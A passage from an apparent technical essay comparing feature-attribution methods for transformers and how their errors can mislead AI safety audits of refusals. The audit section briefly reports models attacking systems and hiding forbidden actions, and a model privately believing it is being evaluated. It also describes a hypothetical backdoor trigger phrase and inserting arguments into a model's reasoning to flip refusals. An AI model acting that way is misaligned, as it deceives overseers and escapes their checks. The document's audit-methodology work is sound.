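| Integrated gradients or the rescale rule | 30.5 | 15.2 | −22.8 |
| Shapley values | 26.9 | 12.9 | −16.9 |
| DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule | 24.9 | 12.4 | −14.5 |
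| Removal effect | 32.5 | 13.2 | −6.1 |

The first three rows add up to 22.85, apart from rounding. RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's second rule, pools the positive parts and the negative parts separately and computes Shapley values for the two groups. Its values are closer to the real Shapley values than the rescale rule's, but none of the complete methods comes close to C's removal effect.

### Contributions that depend on a numerical safeguard

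With the norm, the differences are much larger. The stream is the sum of A = (6, 0) and B = (0, 8), and the logit is 10 times the first coordinate divided by the stream's length.

For Shapley values, we need four scores: 0 with neither component, 10 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. A adds 10 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 8. B adds 0 if it comes first and −4 if it comes second, so its value is −2.

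Integrated gradients from the zero state run into a difficulty, because the logit there would be 0/0. The tiny constant under the square root, here called ε, avoids this. It makes the logit 10x / √(x² + y² + ε), which is 0 at the zero state. After a fraction t of the path, the stream is (6t, 8t), and B's gradient multiplied by B is

−3840t² / (100t² + ε)^(3/2)

Once 100t² is much larger than ε, this is −3.84 / t. In other words, it is B's first-order attribution at the full state, divided by t. The gradient is steeper when the stream is short, because a given change then turns the stream further. The area under 1/t grows without limit as the path starts closer to zero, and only ε keeps it finite. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives B

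−3.84 · (ln(20 / √ε) − 1)

where 20 is twice the length of the stream. If ε is 10⁻⁶, B gets −34.2 and A gets 40.2. If ε is 10⁻⁵, they get −29.8 and 35.8. Every tenfold reduction in ε moves another 4.4 points from B to A, although the model's output hardly changes.

The same calculation works for any component c of a stream r, if ε is small compared with the squared length of r:

integrated gradients of c = DLA of c + (ln(2|r| / √ε) − 1) · first-order attribution of c

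The DLA values add up to the logit and the first-order attributions add up to zero, so adding any multiple of the first-order attributions to the DLA values leaves the total correct. The multiplier depends on a constant that prevents division by zero. Completeness constrains only the sum, so contributions of 40 and −34 to a logit of 6 satisfy it.

Numerical integration adds a second problem. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the logit reaches 99.5% of its final value in the first thousandth of the path, and evenly spaced points mostly miss this part. With 300 points, A gets 24.1 and B gets −24.1, so the sum is about 0.01 instead of 6. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum, which would catch this error. Fixing it would take tens of thousands of evenly spaced points.

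DeepLIFT does even worse if we write the norm as the product of 10x and 1/length. At the zero state, 1/length is 1,000, and the product rule averages this with the actual value of 0.1. If we divide the change in length in proportion to the squares of the two coordinates, A gets about 19,204 and B about −19,198, which also add up to 6.

### Choosing another baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. This argument doesn't hold just before a norm, because the norm discards the vector's length. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method for estimating Shapley values, describes DeepLIFT's reference as a typical, uninformative background value, but a residual stream of length zero is not typical of any transformer.

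Suppose we use (0, 10) as the baseline instead, where A is absent and B is slightly larger than in the input. The stream then has the same length as before, and the baseline logit is still 0.

| Method | Baseline | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 8 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, ε = 10⁻⁶ | (0, 0) | 40.2 | −34.2 |
| Integrated gradients, ε = 10⁻⁵ | (0, 0) | 35.8 | −29.8 |
| Shapley values | (0, 10) | 5.6 | 0.4 |
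| Integrated gradients | (0, 10) | 5.4 | 0.6 |

With the new baseline, the two methods nearly agree and ε no longer matters. B's contribution is now positive, because B is smaller than in the baseline and a smaller B raises the logit. An average state or the stream from a contrasting prompt has a similar advantage as a baseline, unless it points in nearly the opposite direction to the input. The straight line between them then passes close to zero again.

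The choice of baseline also affects attributions for products. Sarpong and Commey take the product x₁ · x₂ with both factors equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each factor ½. From (1, 0), they give 0 to the first and 1 to the second. For a single gate and value, freezing the gate therefore gives the same attributions as a baseline with the gate at its current value and the value at 0. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions, and argue that every study should report its baseline.

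### Methods against axioms

The table applies to logits and log-odds. Biases count as components, and the first three methods use a baseline of zero. "Yes" means the axiom holds even with norms, caps and gates between the components and the score.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DLA | Not with a cap | Zero baseline only | Not with gates | Not with gates | Yes | Not with gates |
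| Gradient times activation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | Depends on rules | Depends on rules | Not with gates | Not with gates | Yes | Not with gates |
| Rescale rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single removal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

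Single removal fails only on completeness. In the example with the norm, the two effects are 6 and −4, which sum to 2. Single removal satisfies the other axioms because it compares two outputs of the same function. If a component never matters, the two outputs are equal. If only one component differs from the baseline, its effect is the entire difference.

Gradient times activation depends on the function only through its derivatives, which are the same for every implementation, are zero for a null player and add when functions are added. It also satisfies symmetry, because if F treats two components alike and they have equal values, their derivatives are equal. Sarpong and Commey leave the symmetry cell blank in their table of methods and axioms, but the proof holds for any differentiable score. A norm, a cap or a gate is enough on its own to break completeness. The attributions summed to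 0 instead of 6 with the norm, 12.6 instead of 22.85 with the cap and 12 instead of 6 with the gate. A norm also breaks sensitivity. With A alone in the stream, the logit is 10, but the product of A and its gradient is almost zero.

Integrated gradients satisfy the null player axiom, linearity and implementation invariance because the gradient does. They also satisfy symmetry, because two components that start equal and end equal stay equal along a straight line. Shapley values satisfy the null player axiom and symmetry because they average over all orders. They satisfy linearity and implementation invariance because they use only scores. They satisfy completeness because the steps in each order add up to the full difference.

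### Exchanging the gate and the value

If only the final norm follows the components, DLA's contributions add up to the logit, and components with equal vectors get equal shares. DLA satisfies sensitivity only because its implied baseline removes every component. If the baseline lacks only B, the logit changes from 10 to 6, but DLA still gives B zero. If the logit is also softcapped, the contributions add up to the raw logit instead of the capped one.

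Gates cause more trouble if we freeze them to extend DLA to earlier components. Suppose a neuron in a bilinear layer, which multiplies a gate by a value without applying Swish, has a gate of 2 that depends on component A and a value of 3 that depends on component B. Freezing the gate attributes 0 to A and 6 to B. If we swap the two weight matrices, the gate depends on B and the value on A. The neuron's output is the same for every input, because multiplication works in either order, but freezing the gate now attributes 6 to A and 0 to B. Training doesn't favor either arrangement, so the attribution depends on which one the model happened to learn.

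The null player and symmetry axioms also fail for the same reason. If a layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, its output is always zero and neither component can affect it, but freezing the gates gives A −6 and B +6, which violates the null player axiom. Symmetry fails when both factors are 2, because swapping them doesn't change the product, but freezing one gives it 0 and the other 4. In a SwiGLU layer, exchanging the matrices does change the function, since only the gate passes through Swish, but the choice of which factor to freeze is still a convention.

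### The rescale rule and relevance propagation

Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks on which DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. The networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0. For the input (3, 1), both output 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, while integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

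Subtracting F₂ from F₁ gives a network that always outputs zero, but the rescale rule assigns −0.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. Any method that is linear but not implementation invariant must fail the null player axiom in this way. A similar construction breaks symmetry. Replacing x₁ with 3x₁ gives the same contributions at the input (1, 1). The sum F₁(x₁, x₂) + F₂(x₂, x₁) is then symmetric in the two inputs, but x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1.5. These examples contradict Sarpong and Commey, who say DeepLIFT satisfies the null player and symmetry axioms and list the rescale rule as implementation invariant in one of their tables.

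Whether layer-wise relevance propagation gives F₁ and F₂ the same attributions depends on its rules. Sundararajan and colleagues report that it also treats the two networks differently. But Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it is identical to gradient times input if biases receive their own shares and all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLU is. In that case, both networks assign 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias.

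The problem returns with gates, even under the half rule. Suppose x is 2 and y is 3. The products x · (x · y) and (x · x) · y both equal 12. In the first, x gets half of the total as the outer factor and a quarter as the inner one, so x gets 9 and y gets 3. In the second, each gets 6. The difference between the two products is always zero, but x gets 3 and y gets −3, so the null player axiom fails as well. Symmetry fails for x · (y · z) when the three factors are equal, because x gets half of the total while y and z get a quarter each.

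Many versions of relevance propagation add small stabilizing terms to their denominators, which keep the method from being exactly linear and break completeness. The rule for the attention softmax can also break completeness. Jantsch and colleagues gave up completeness in that rule to get a more robust gradient.

### When the score is a probability

The last softmax does not change the row for integrated gradients, Shapley values or single removal, because we can apply these methods to a probability as well as to a logit. DLA and DeepLIFT normally stop at the logit, so their contributions don't add up to the probability. If we use them to explain the probability, a component that raises all logits equally gets a nonzero contribution even though it is a null player. Implementation invariance fails too, as Lerma and Lucas showed with an altered image classifier. Shrikumar and colleagues remove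 the part shared by all classes by subtracting each component's mean contribution over the classes.

One reason to avoid attributing the probability is that it is bounded, so completeness forces the contributions to shrink when there is more evidence for the same answer. Suppose a sigmoid is applied to x₁ + x₂, so the output is 0.5 when both are zero. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the output rises to almost 1 and x₁'s contribution is about 0.5. If x₂ is also 100, the output is still almost 1, so each contribution is only about 0.25.

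### Do the axioms make a method more accurate?

Jantsch and colleagues compared several methods for ranking input tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each method by how much of the right answer's probability remained when they kept only the top-ranked tokens, minus how much remained when they removed those tokens. A higher score is better.

| Method | Factual prompts | Reading comprehension |
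|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 |

Integrated gradients, the only one of these methods that satisfies all six axioms, did better than gradient times input but worse than two methods that do not satisfy completeness. The winning method's developers made this comparison, and they removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, which is itself a choice of baseline. Still, the results do not suggest that satisfying more axioms makes a ranking more accurate.

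### Is there only one method that satisfies the axioms?

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proved that, given the scores v(S), his values are the only ones that satisfy completeness, symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom. The proof uses games in which v(S) is 1 when S contains every member of a certain group and 0 otherwise. The members are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally, and everyone else is a null player and gets 0. Every possible set of scores is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the values for any scores.

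In the example with the norm, the presence of A adds 10 to the score, and the presence of both A and B subtracts 4. A gets all of the 10 and half of the −4, which is 8. B gets the other half of the −4, which is −2.

The theorem takes the scores v(S) as given, but to define them the analyst must first decide what it means for a component to be absent, and that choice is disputed. When features are correlated, replacing missing features with independent random values gives different Shapley values from replacing them with values that fit the remaining features, and the axioms do not determine which replacement to use.

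Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients are unique. They claimed that only methods that add up gradients along a path satisfy completeness, linearity, null player and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gave counterexamples to the first claim, and Lerma and Lucas found other symmetric paths. Such a path can follow the straight line whenever two components have equal values and bend everywhere else, because the symmetry axiom restricts only the case of equal values.

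Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the result by adding assumptions. They start from a weaker theorem, which also requires that no component gets a negative contribution if moving any component toward the input never lowers the score. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this requirement along with completeness, linearity and null player are exactly the averages over paths on which no component reverses direction. Shapley values also belong to this family, because each order of switching components is a path along the edges of a box.

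Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need at least one more assumption to single out integrated gradients. One option is to allow only a single path, require symmetry, and require that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the contributions unchanged. Another is proportionality: if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, each input's contribution must be proportional to its size. This makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning.

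Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with integrated gradients on the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂. Shapley values credit each input with half of the output, whereas integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to x₁, which appears a hundred times in the product. The second answer seems more reasonable here. The choice is less obvious for min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs. For the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign everything to x₁, and Shapley values assign ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

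These theorems also assume that the function is well behaved everywhere between the baseline and the input. A norm meets this condition at the zero state only because of ε. For each value of ε, integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies the chosen axioms, but component A's attribution is 40.2 for one value of ε and 35.8 for another.

### What complete methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how the output responds to a change in one feature. The user must decide from the attribution alone which of two given behaviours, such as rising or falling, the output shows near the current input.

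The theorem applies to methods that are complete and "linear" in a narrower sense than above. Here, "linear" means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

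Under these premises, no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In Bilodeau and colleagues' terms, the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour and the chance of correctly detecting the second add up to at most 1, when each is measured on its own worst-case model.

For example, suppose a model depends on one feature, and its output is 3 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 5 at the input, where the feature is 1. Every complete and linear method gives the feature a contribution of 2. But the output could be rising or falling at 1, since the curve can bend between 0 and 1. By changing the output at the baseline, we can combine either behaviour with any contribution. A positive contribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a contribution of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

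The theorem considers the worst model in a large class, and training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no better than chance on images.

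A second, valid objection is that these methods were never meant to describe small changes, since completeness concerns the difference from the baseline. But users do interpret them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured outcome.

For language models, the theorem's most important premise is that the model class is rich. An analyst who explains a logit from the final residual stream knows the exact function, so the class contains only that function and the theorem does not apply. The theorem is relevant to early heads and input tokens, because dozens of layers separate these from the logit. Even then, the theorem concerns features that vary over a range of values, so it fits changes to an embedding vector better than replacing one word with another.

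Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, an incomplete method, always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. The gradient offers no such guarantee for larger changes, so the theorem does not show that incomplete methods are reliable in general. For larger changes, they propose running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For ten features and a model whose output changes at a limited rate, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The theorem shows that two of the axioms behind integrated gradients and Shapley values are not enough to answer questions about changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate this when they describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, since integrated gradients and Shapley values do satisfy their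 axioms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, complete and stable across models when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that contributions add up. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A faithful ranking would order the two features differently for each model, but a stable ranking must keep the same order, so a ranking can be both only if it leaves the pair unranked. This does not limit the attribution of a single released model, but a ranking found in one model may not hold for another trained in the same way.

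## When do these errors mislead a safety audit?

A safety audit examines a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, before release or after something has gone wrong. Auditors use attributions to find what drives a refusal, to check whether a suspicious feature influenced an answer, and to rule out possible causes. An attribution error matters if it changes what they conclude.

### How audits use attributions

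Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods the company tried in its alignment assessment. The others were features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to pick recognizable patterns out of a model's activity) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state).

Another tool from the same audit turns internal states into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector and another to reconstruct it from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly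 reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and prompt changes.

This kind of description is evidence of what the model represents. An auditor also has to trace the belief's effect with an attribution or an intervention before claiming that the belief changed the model's answer.

Developers increasingly want such evidence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks fully toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. Another is that Claude and other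 models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what drove those decisions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up ambitious reverse engineering for problems on which it can measure progress.

### A refusal attribution three times too large

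*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of refusals in open models, shows in detail how an attribution can go wrong. It tries to identify which components make OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from the research institute Ai2, refuse a request.

The score was the residual stream's projection onto a "refusal direction" at layer 16, just before the model begins its answer. This direction is the difference between the average stream on requests the model refuses and the average on requests it accepts. Each component's contribution was the projection of its output onto the same direction. These contributions should add up to the score, but their sum was 3.05 times the score.

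The error arose because the calculation skipped a norm. OLMo-3 normalizes the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, but the calculation used the unnormalized outputs, which were larger. Llama-3.1-8B has no norm at that point, and its contributions added up to 1.0008 times the true value without any correction.

The study did have a check on the sum, but it only required the total to be at least 0.90 of the true value. This catches missing components and lets any overshoot pass. Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with a two-sided check that accepts totals between 0.90 and 1.10, and then corrected the contributions by multiplying each head's or MLP's output, coordinate by coordinate, by

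g = γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here x is the whole output of the layer before the norm, and γ is the norm's learned weights. This is the same frozen divisor that DLA uses for the final norm, applied to every layer. The total became 0.9999.

The correction shrank some contributions more than others, because each layer has its own divisor. The MLPs' share of the refusal score rose from 0.23 to 0.384. If both figures are shares of the calculated total, the original method had inflated the MLPs' contributions by a factor of about 1.8 and the rest, mostly from attention heads, by about 3.8. An audit based on the original result would have given attention too much credit for refusals. The learned weights can also change the ranking of heads within a single layer.

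The companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), uses the corrected contributions. Measured against matched controls, the most important head supplies only 11.7% of the heads' total effect on the refusal direction. The top ten heads supply 45%, and reaching 80% takes 67 heads. An auditor looking for a single "refusal head" in OLMo-3 would therefore not find one.

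The paper's main conclusion rests on an intervention, so it did not depend on the correction. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of requests with similar wording but different intent, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about handling them honestly. Copying the internal state from one request to the other changed the projection onto the refusal direction. The table shows the average change over 23 pairs when the whole state was copied and when only certain directions were copied.

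| What was copied | Change in the refusal score |
|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 |
| Three directions for moral content | −0.0282 |
| One direction for harm | −0.0261 |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 |

The harm direction alone has almost the same effect as all three moral directions together, and most of the total effect lies outside the moral directions. In a larger set of 42 pairs, widening the moral subspace from 3 to 16 directions raised its share of the effect on a separate moral-judgment score from 0.46 to 0.66, but its share of the effect on refusal stayed at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusals in OLMo-3 depend on a cue for harm and depend little on the rest of what the model represents about morality. The evidence that refusal and judgment differ is still incomplete, because the confidence interval from a direct test includes zero.

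These results were identical before and after the correction because the intervention runs the real model, with all its normalization layers, and doesn't use the faulty sum.

Even though the corrected contributions total 0.9999, they do not measure the effect of removing a head, because removing one would change its layer's divisor, as in Gemma 2.

### When the refusal score has no room to move

Interventions can also mislead. When Reblitz-Richardson copied internal states between paired requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the change in the refusal score varied in sign from pair to pair, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The same copying moved the moral judgment score consistently, which suggests that the refusal result was not due to a fault in the experiment.

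The difference arose because Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests at the start, so its refusal score was saturated and had little room to move. Calculations from the saved results showed that no feasible number of additional prompts of the same kind could resolve the question.

The choice of layer can also mislead an audit. At layer 16, adding harmful content to a harmless request raised Llama's refusal score by 0.142, but removing harmful content from a harmful request changed it by only −0.014 (confidence interval −0.084 to 0.052). The same removal at layers 8, 12 and 14 lowered the score by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20. The refusal was apparently determined before layer 16, so the intervention there came too late. An auditor who tested only layer 16 could miss this and conclude that Llama's refusals, once triggered, no longer depend on the harmful content.

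At layer 12 in Llama, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal, about the same as the 0.79 for moral judgment. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral content broadly, unlike OLMo-3's, so an auditor cannot assume that a finding about refusals in one model holds for another.

A test on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, produced a similar false negative. Reblitz-Richardson inserted into the model's reasoning an argument that a harmful request was legitimate, and none of seven refusals changed. With so few cases, the true rate of change could have been as high as 43%. In a later experiment with arguments of increasing strength, the strongest argument turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 in a repeat run.

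### What each kind of error does to an audit

The errors in the earlier sections come from different operations, but an auditor can group them by what they do to a conclusion.

| Error | Example | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A missed cause | A component acts only through a frozen gate | "This did not influence the answer" |
| An inflated cause | The calculation skips a norm after a layer | "This is the main cause" |
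| A wrong sign | Removing a head raises a logit that the head appears to support | "Strengthening this makes refusals more likely" |
| The wrong output | The attribution explains a raw logit, but the claim concerns a probability | "This makes the model likely to refuse" |

**Missed causes** are probably the most dangerous errors, because they leave auditors with no reason to look further. For example, a hidden trigger phrase might make a model comply with harmful requests by opening the gate of a neuron that suppresses refusals. An attribution that freezes the gate would give the phrase no credit. Direct logit attribution (DLA) also gives almost no credit to confidence neurons, which act through the final normalization.

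**Inflated causes** are easier to discover, since removing the component has less effect than the attribution predicts. Until someone removes it, developers can look in the wrong part of the model. Inflated causes also make other components' shares look smaller, as happened to the MLPs in OLMo-3.

**Wrong signs** matter most when a developer acts on the attribution, for example by strengthening a component that seems to support refusals. For the final norm, a wrong sign is more likely when the DLA is small. The effect of removing a component is its DLA plus a correction, which is the remaining score times the relative change in the stream's length. If the remaining score is a log-odds of 5 and removing a head changes the length by up to 2%, the correction is at most 0.1. A DLA of 0.5 then has the right sign for the direct path, but a DLA of 0.05 may not.

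**Explaining the wrong output** can mislead an audit even when every number is correct. The OLMo-3 attribution explained a projection onto the refusal direction, not the model's decision to refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson removed this direction from the stream at layer 16 while the model wrote its answers, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. In a separate test, however, editing the refusal direction out of the model's weights lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero. An auditor therefore can't infer from a head's contribution to the direction how removing the head would affect refusals. Similarly, attributing the log-odds between "Sorry" and "Sure" explains the first word of a reply, but not whether the rest contains harmful help.

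### Why "nothing contributes" is weaker evidence

An auditor can show that something contributes to an answer by finding one path through which it has an effect, but ruling out every contribution of a certain kind requires considering all the paths that the method froze or left out. The auditor can also miss redundant components, because removing any one of them alone may have no effect. Finding no effect on one prompt is also weak evidence that there is none on other prompts.

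Suppose a hypothetical method flags 60% of real causes and 5% of components that are not causes. A flag then multiplies the odds that a component is a cause by 12, while no flag divides them by only about 2.4. This asymmetry would shrink or reverse if the method raised many false alarms. But a positive finding also gives auditors a specific component to test, and a single intervention can refute it. Checking a negative finding may require testing thousands of components and their combinations.

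An exact sum does not help, because the method has already given the missed cause's credit to other components.

A negative finding is stronger if the auditor shows that the method can detect a known cause under the same conditions. Reblitz-Richardson ran this check when measuring how much of OLMo-3's refusal direction lies in the subspace for moral content, by also scoring directions already known to be moral, each against a subspace built without it. Just before the model's answer, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions with the same statistics as the model's activity was 0.557. Since the test could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position, a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that it was unrelated to morality.

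The test failed because the stream varies in only about 15 effective dimensions at that position, compared with 40 or more in the request text. With so few dimensions, random directions overlap with almost any other direction. The auditor can test at another position or use a different measure. Either way, the auditor should report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### A misleading sum without a nonlinear cause

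DLA can also mislead for reasons other than norms, caps and gates. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found later heads that erase an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a small four-layer research model.

The earlier head is in the first layer. To track its output b through the model, the researchers computed a · b / |b|², where a is the residual stream at a later point. This ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if the stream has no component in b's direction. It stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output. When the researchers removed that output from the six heads' value inputs, the ratio after the third layer's attention stayed at 0.91, so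 the erasure was mostly a response to the earlier head.

This is a gap between a direct and a total effect, so it could happen in a linear model. If the first head contributes +1 to a logit and the erasing heads respond with −0.9, the DLA values add up correctly, but removing the first head lowers the logit by only 0.1. Recomputing the final norm would not reveal the missing effect, because it runs through later heads, but a gradient that includes those heads' values would, even with the attention weights frozen.

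Janiak and colleagues measured how much the first head and the erasing heads each contributed to the difference between the model's top two logits on 30 samples of text. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what the first head appeared to contribute.

They also wrote four prompts on which DLA gives the first head substantial credit. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to DLA, the head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same across 300 texts, while the contributions of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal. The first head's contribution was therefore nearly constant and not a response to the cupboard prompt. The test does not measure how much of that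 contribution the later heads erased on these four prompts.

Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and using prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions cancel in the average. Audits of refusals especially need varied prompts. If the model refuses every prompt in the test set, a head that always favours "Sorry" will look like a cause of refusals. Adding requests that the model accepts would show that the head favours "Sorry" on those too.

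### A checking procedure

An auditor can catch most of these problems with five checks:

1. Identify every norm, cap, gate and router between the component and the output. Look especially for norms after the attention layers and MLPs, as in OLMo-3 and Gemma 2.
2. Compare the sum of the contributions with the actual output, and investigate totals that are too high as well as too low.
3. Remove the most important contributions one at a time and recompute the norm and any cap.
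4. Intervene in the full model, allowing later layers to respond, and compare the result with a control intervention of the same size.
5. State which output the attribution explains, at which layer and token, and relative to which baseline.

For the comparison in the second step, a ratio is unreliable when the output is close to zero, since an error of 0.05 is 50% of an output of 0.1 but only 1% of an output of 5. Reporting the absolute difference as well avoids this problem. Errors in different layers can also cancel in the total, so it is safer to check that the heads of each layer add up to what that layer wrote. Passing the check shows only that the contributions add up correctly for this run.

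The control in the fourth step can change the conclusion. An earlier experiment in the same research programme steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harm and reversed 23% of its replies, which suggested that the direction influenced the model's decisions. Reblitz-Richardson later compared the harm direction with 20 random directions of equal length. The harm direction reversed no replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% or 83%, depending on their length. If any sufficiently large push can reverse a reply, a reversal is weak evidence that a particular direction influences the model's decisions.

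The first three checks take little work: they need only the model's configuration, one run with saved activations, and a new divisor for each component tested. Full interventions need more runs, and good test prompts can be even harder to obtain. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 48 new pairs of requests to repeat the OLMo-3 experiment, but only 19 passed a screening test of how the model responded to them. Resolving the difference between refusal and moral judgment would take about 140 pairs. An auditor can save effort by intervening only on the components that a positive conclusion depends on, but this does not work for a claim that nothing contributes.

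### Are the errors large enough to matter?

Arguably, these errors often do not mislead a safety audit. The sum for Llama-3.1-8B was almost exact without a correction, and Chlenski and colleagues found that the effect of rescaling by the final norm was small compared with the direct effect of deleting a sentence. OLMo-3's threefold error did not change the study's main conclusion. If an audit uses attributions only to choose which components to test, a moderate error leads to a few wasted tests.

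Other sources of error can be larger than these. Outside auditors usually cannot see inside a closed model, so they may study an open one instead. Chlenski and colleagues tested this substitution with eleven models on yes-or-no questions. For a typical pair of models, one model's log-odds explained 72% of the variance in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences from one model's prompt explained only 45% of the variance in the same effects for the other. Two models can therefore give the same answer while relying on different parts of the prompt.

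Average attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a typical shared variance of 90%, but one model's attention explained only about 0.5% of the variance in how another responded to deleted sentences. An outside auditor would therefore gain little from correcting for normalization in a model other than the one being audited. Deleting parts of the prompt and measuring the closed model's own log-odds avoids linear approximations, but it requires token probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families did not provide.

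However, an error that is small on average can still be large for the model being audited. The same calculation was almost exact for Llama and wrong by a factor of three for OLMo-3. The errors are also largest for components that work through norms, gates or attention, and an auditor may be trying to rule out one of these as a cause. The first three checks take little enough work to do every time, and an intervention is worth the extra work when a claim could affect a decision about releasing a model.

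No one knows how often these errors reach published audits. Reblitz-Richardson documents six kinds of measurement failure, all within one research programme. Each appeared in only one or two of four models. The list includes only failures that someone noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many others produced a plausible number and went unexamined.
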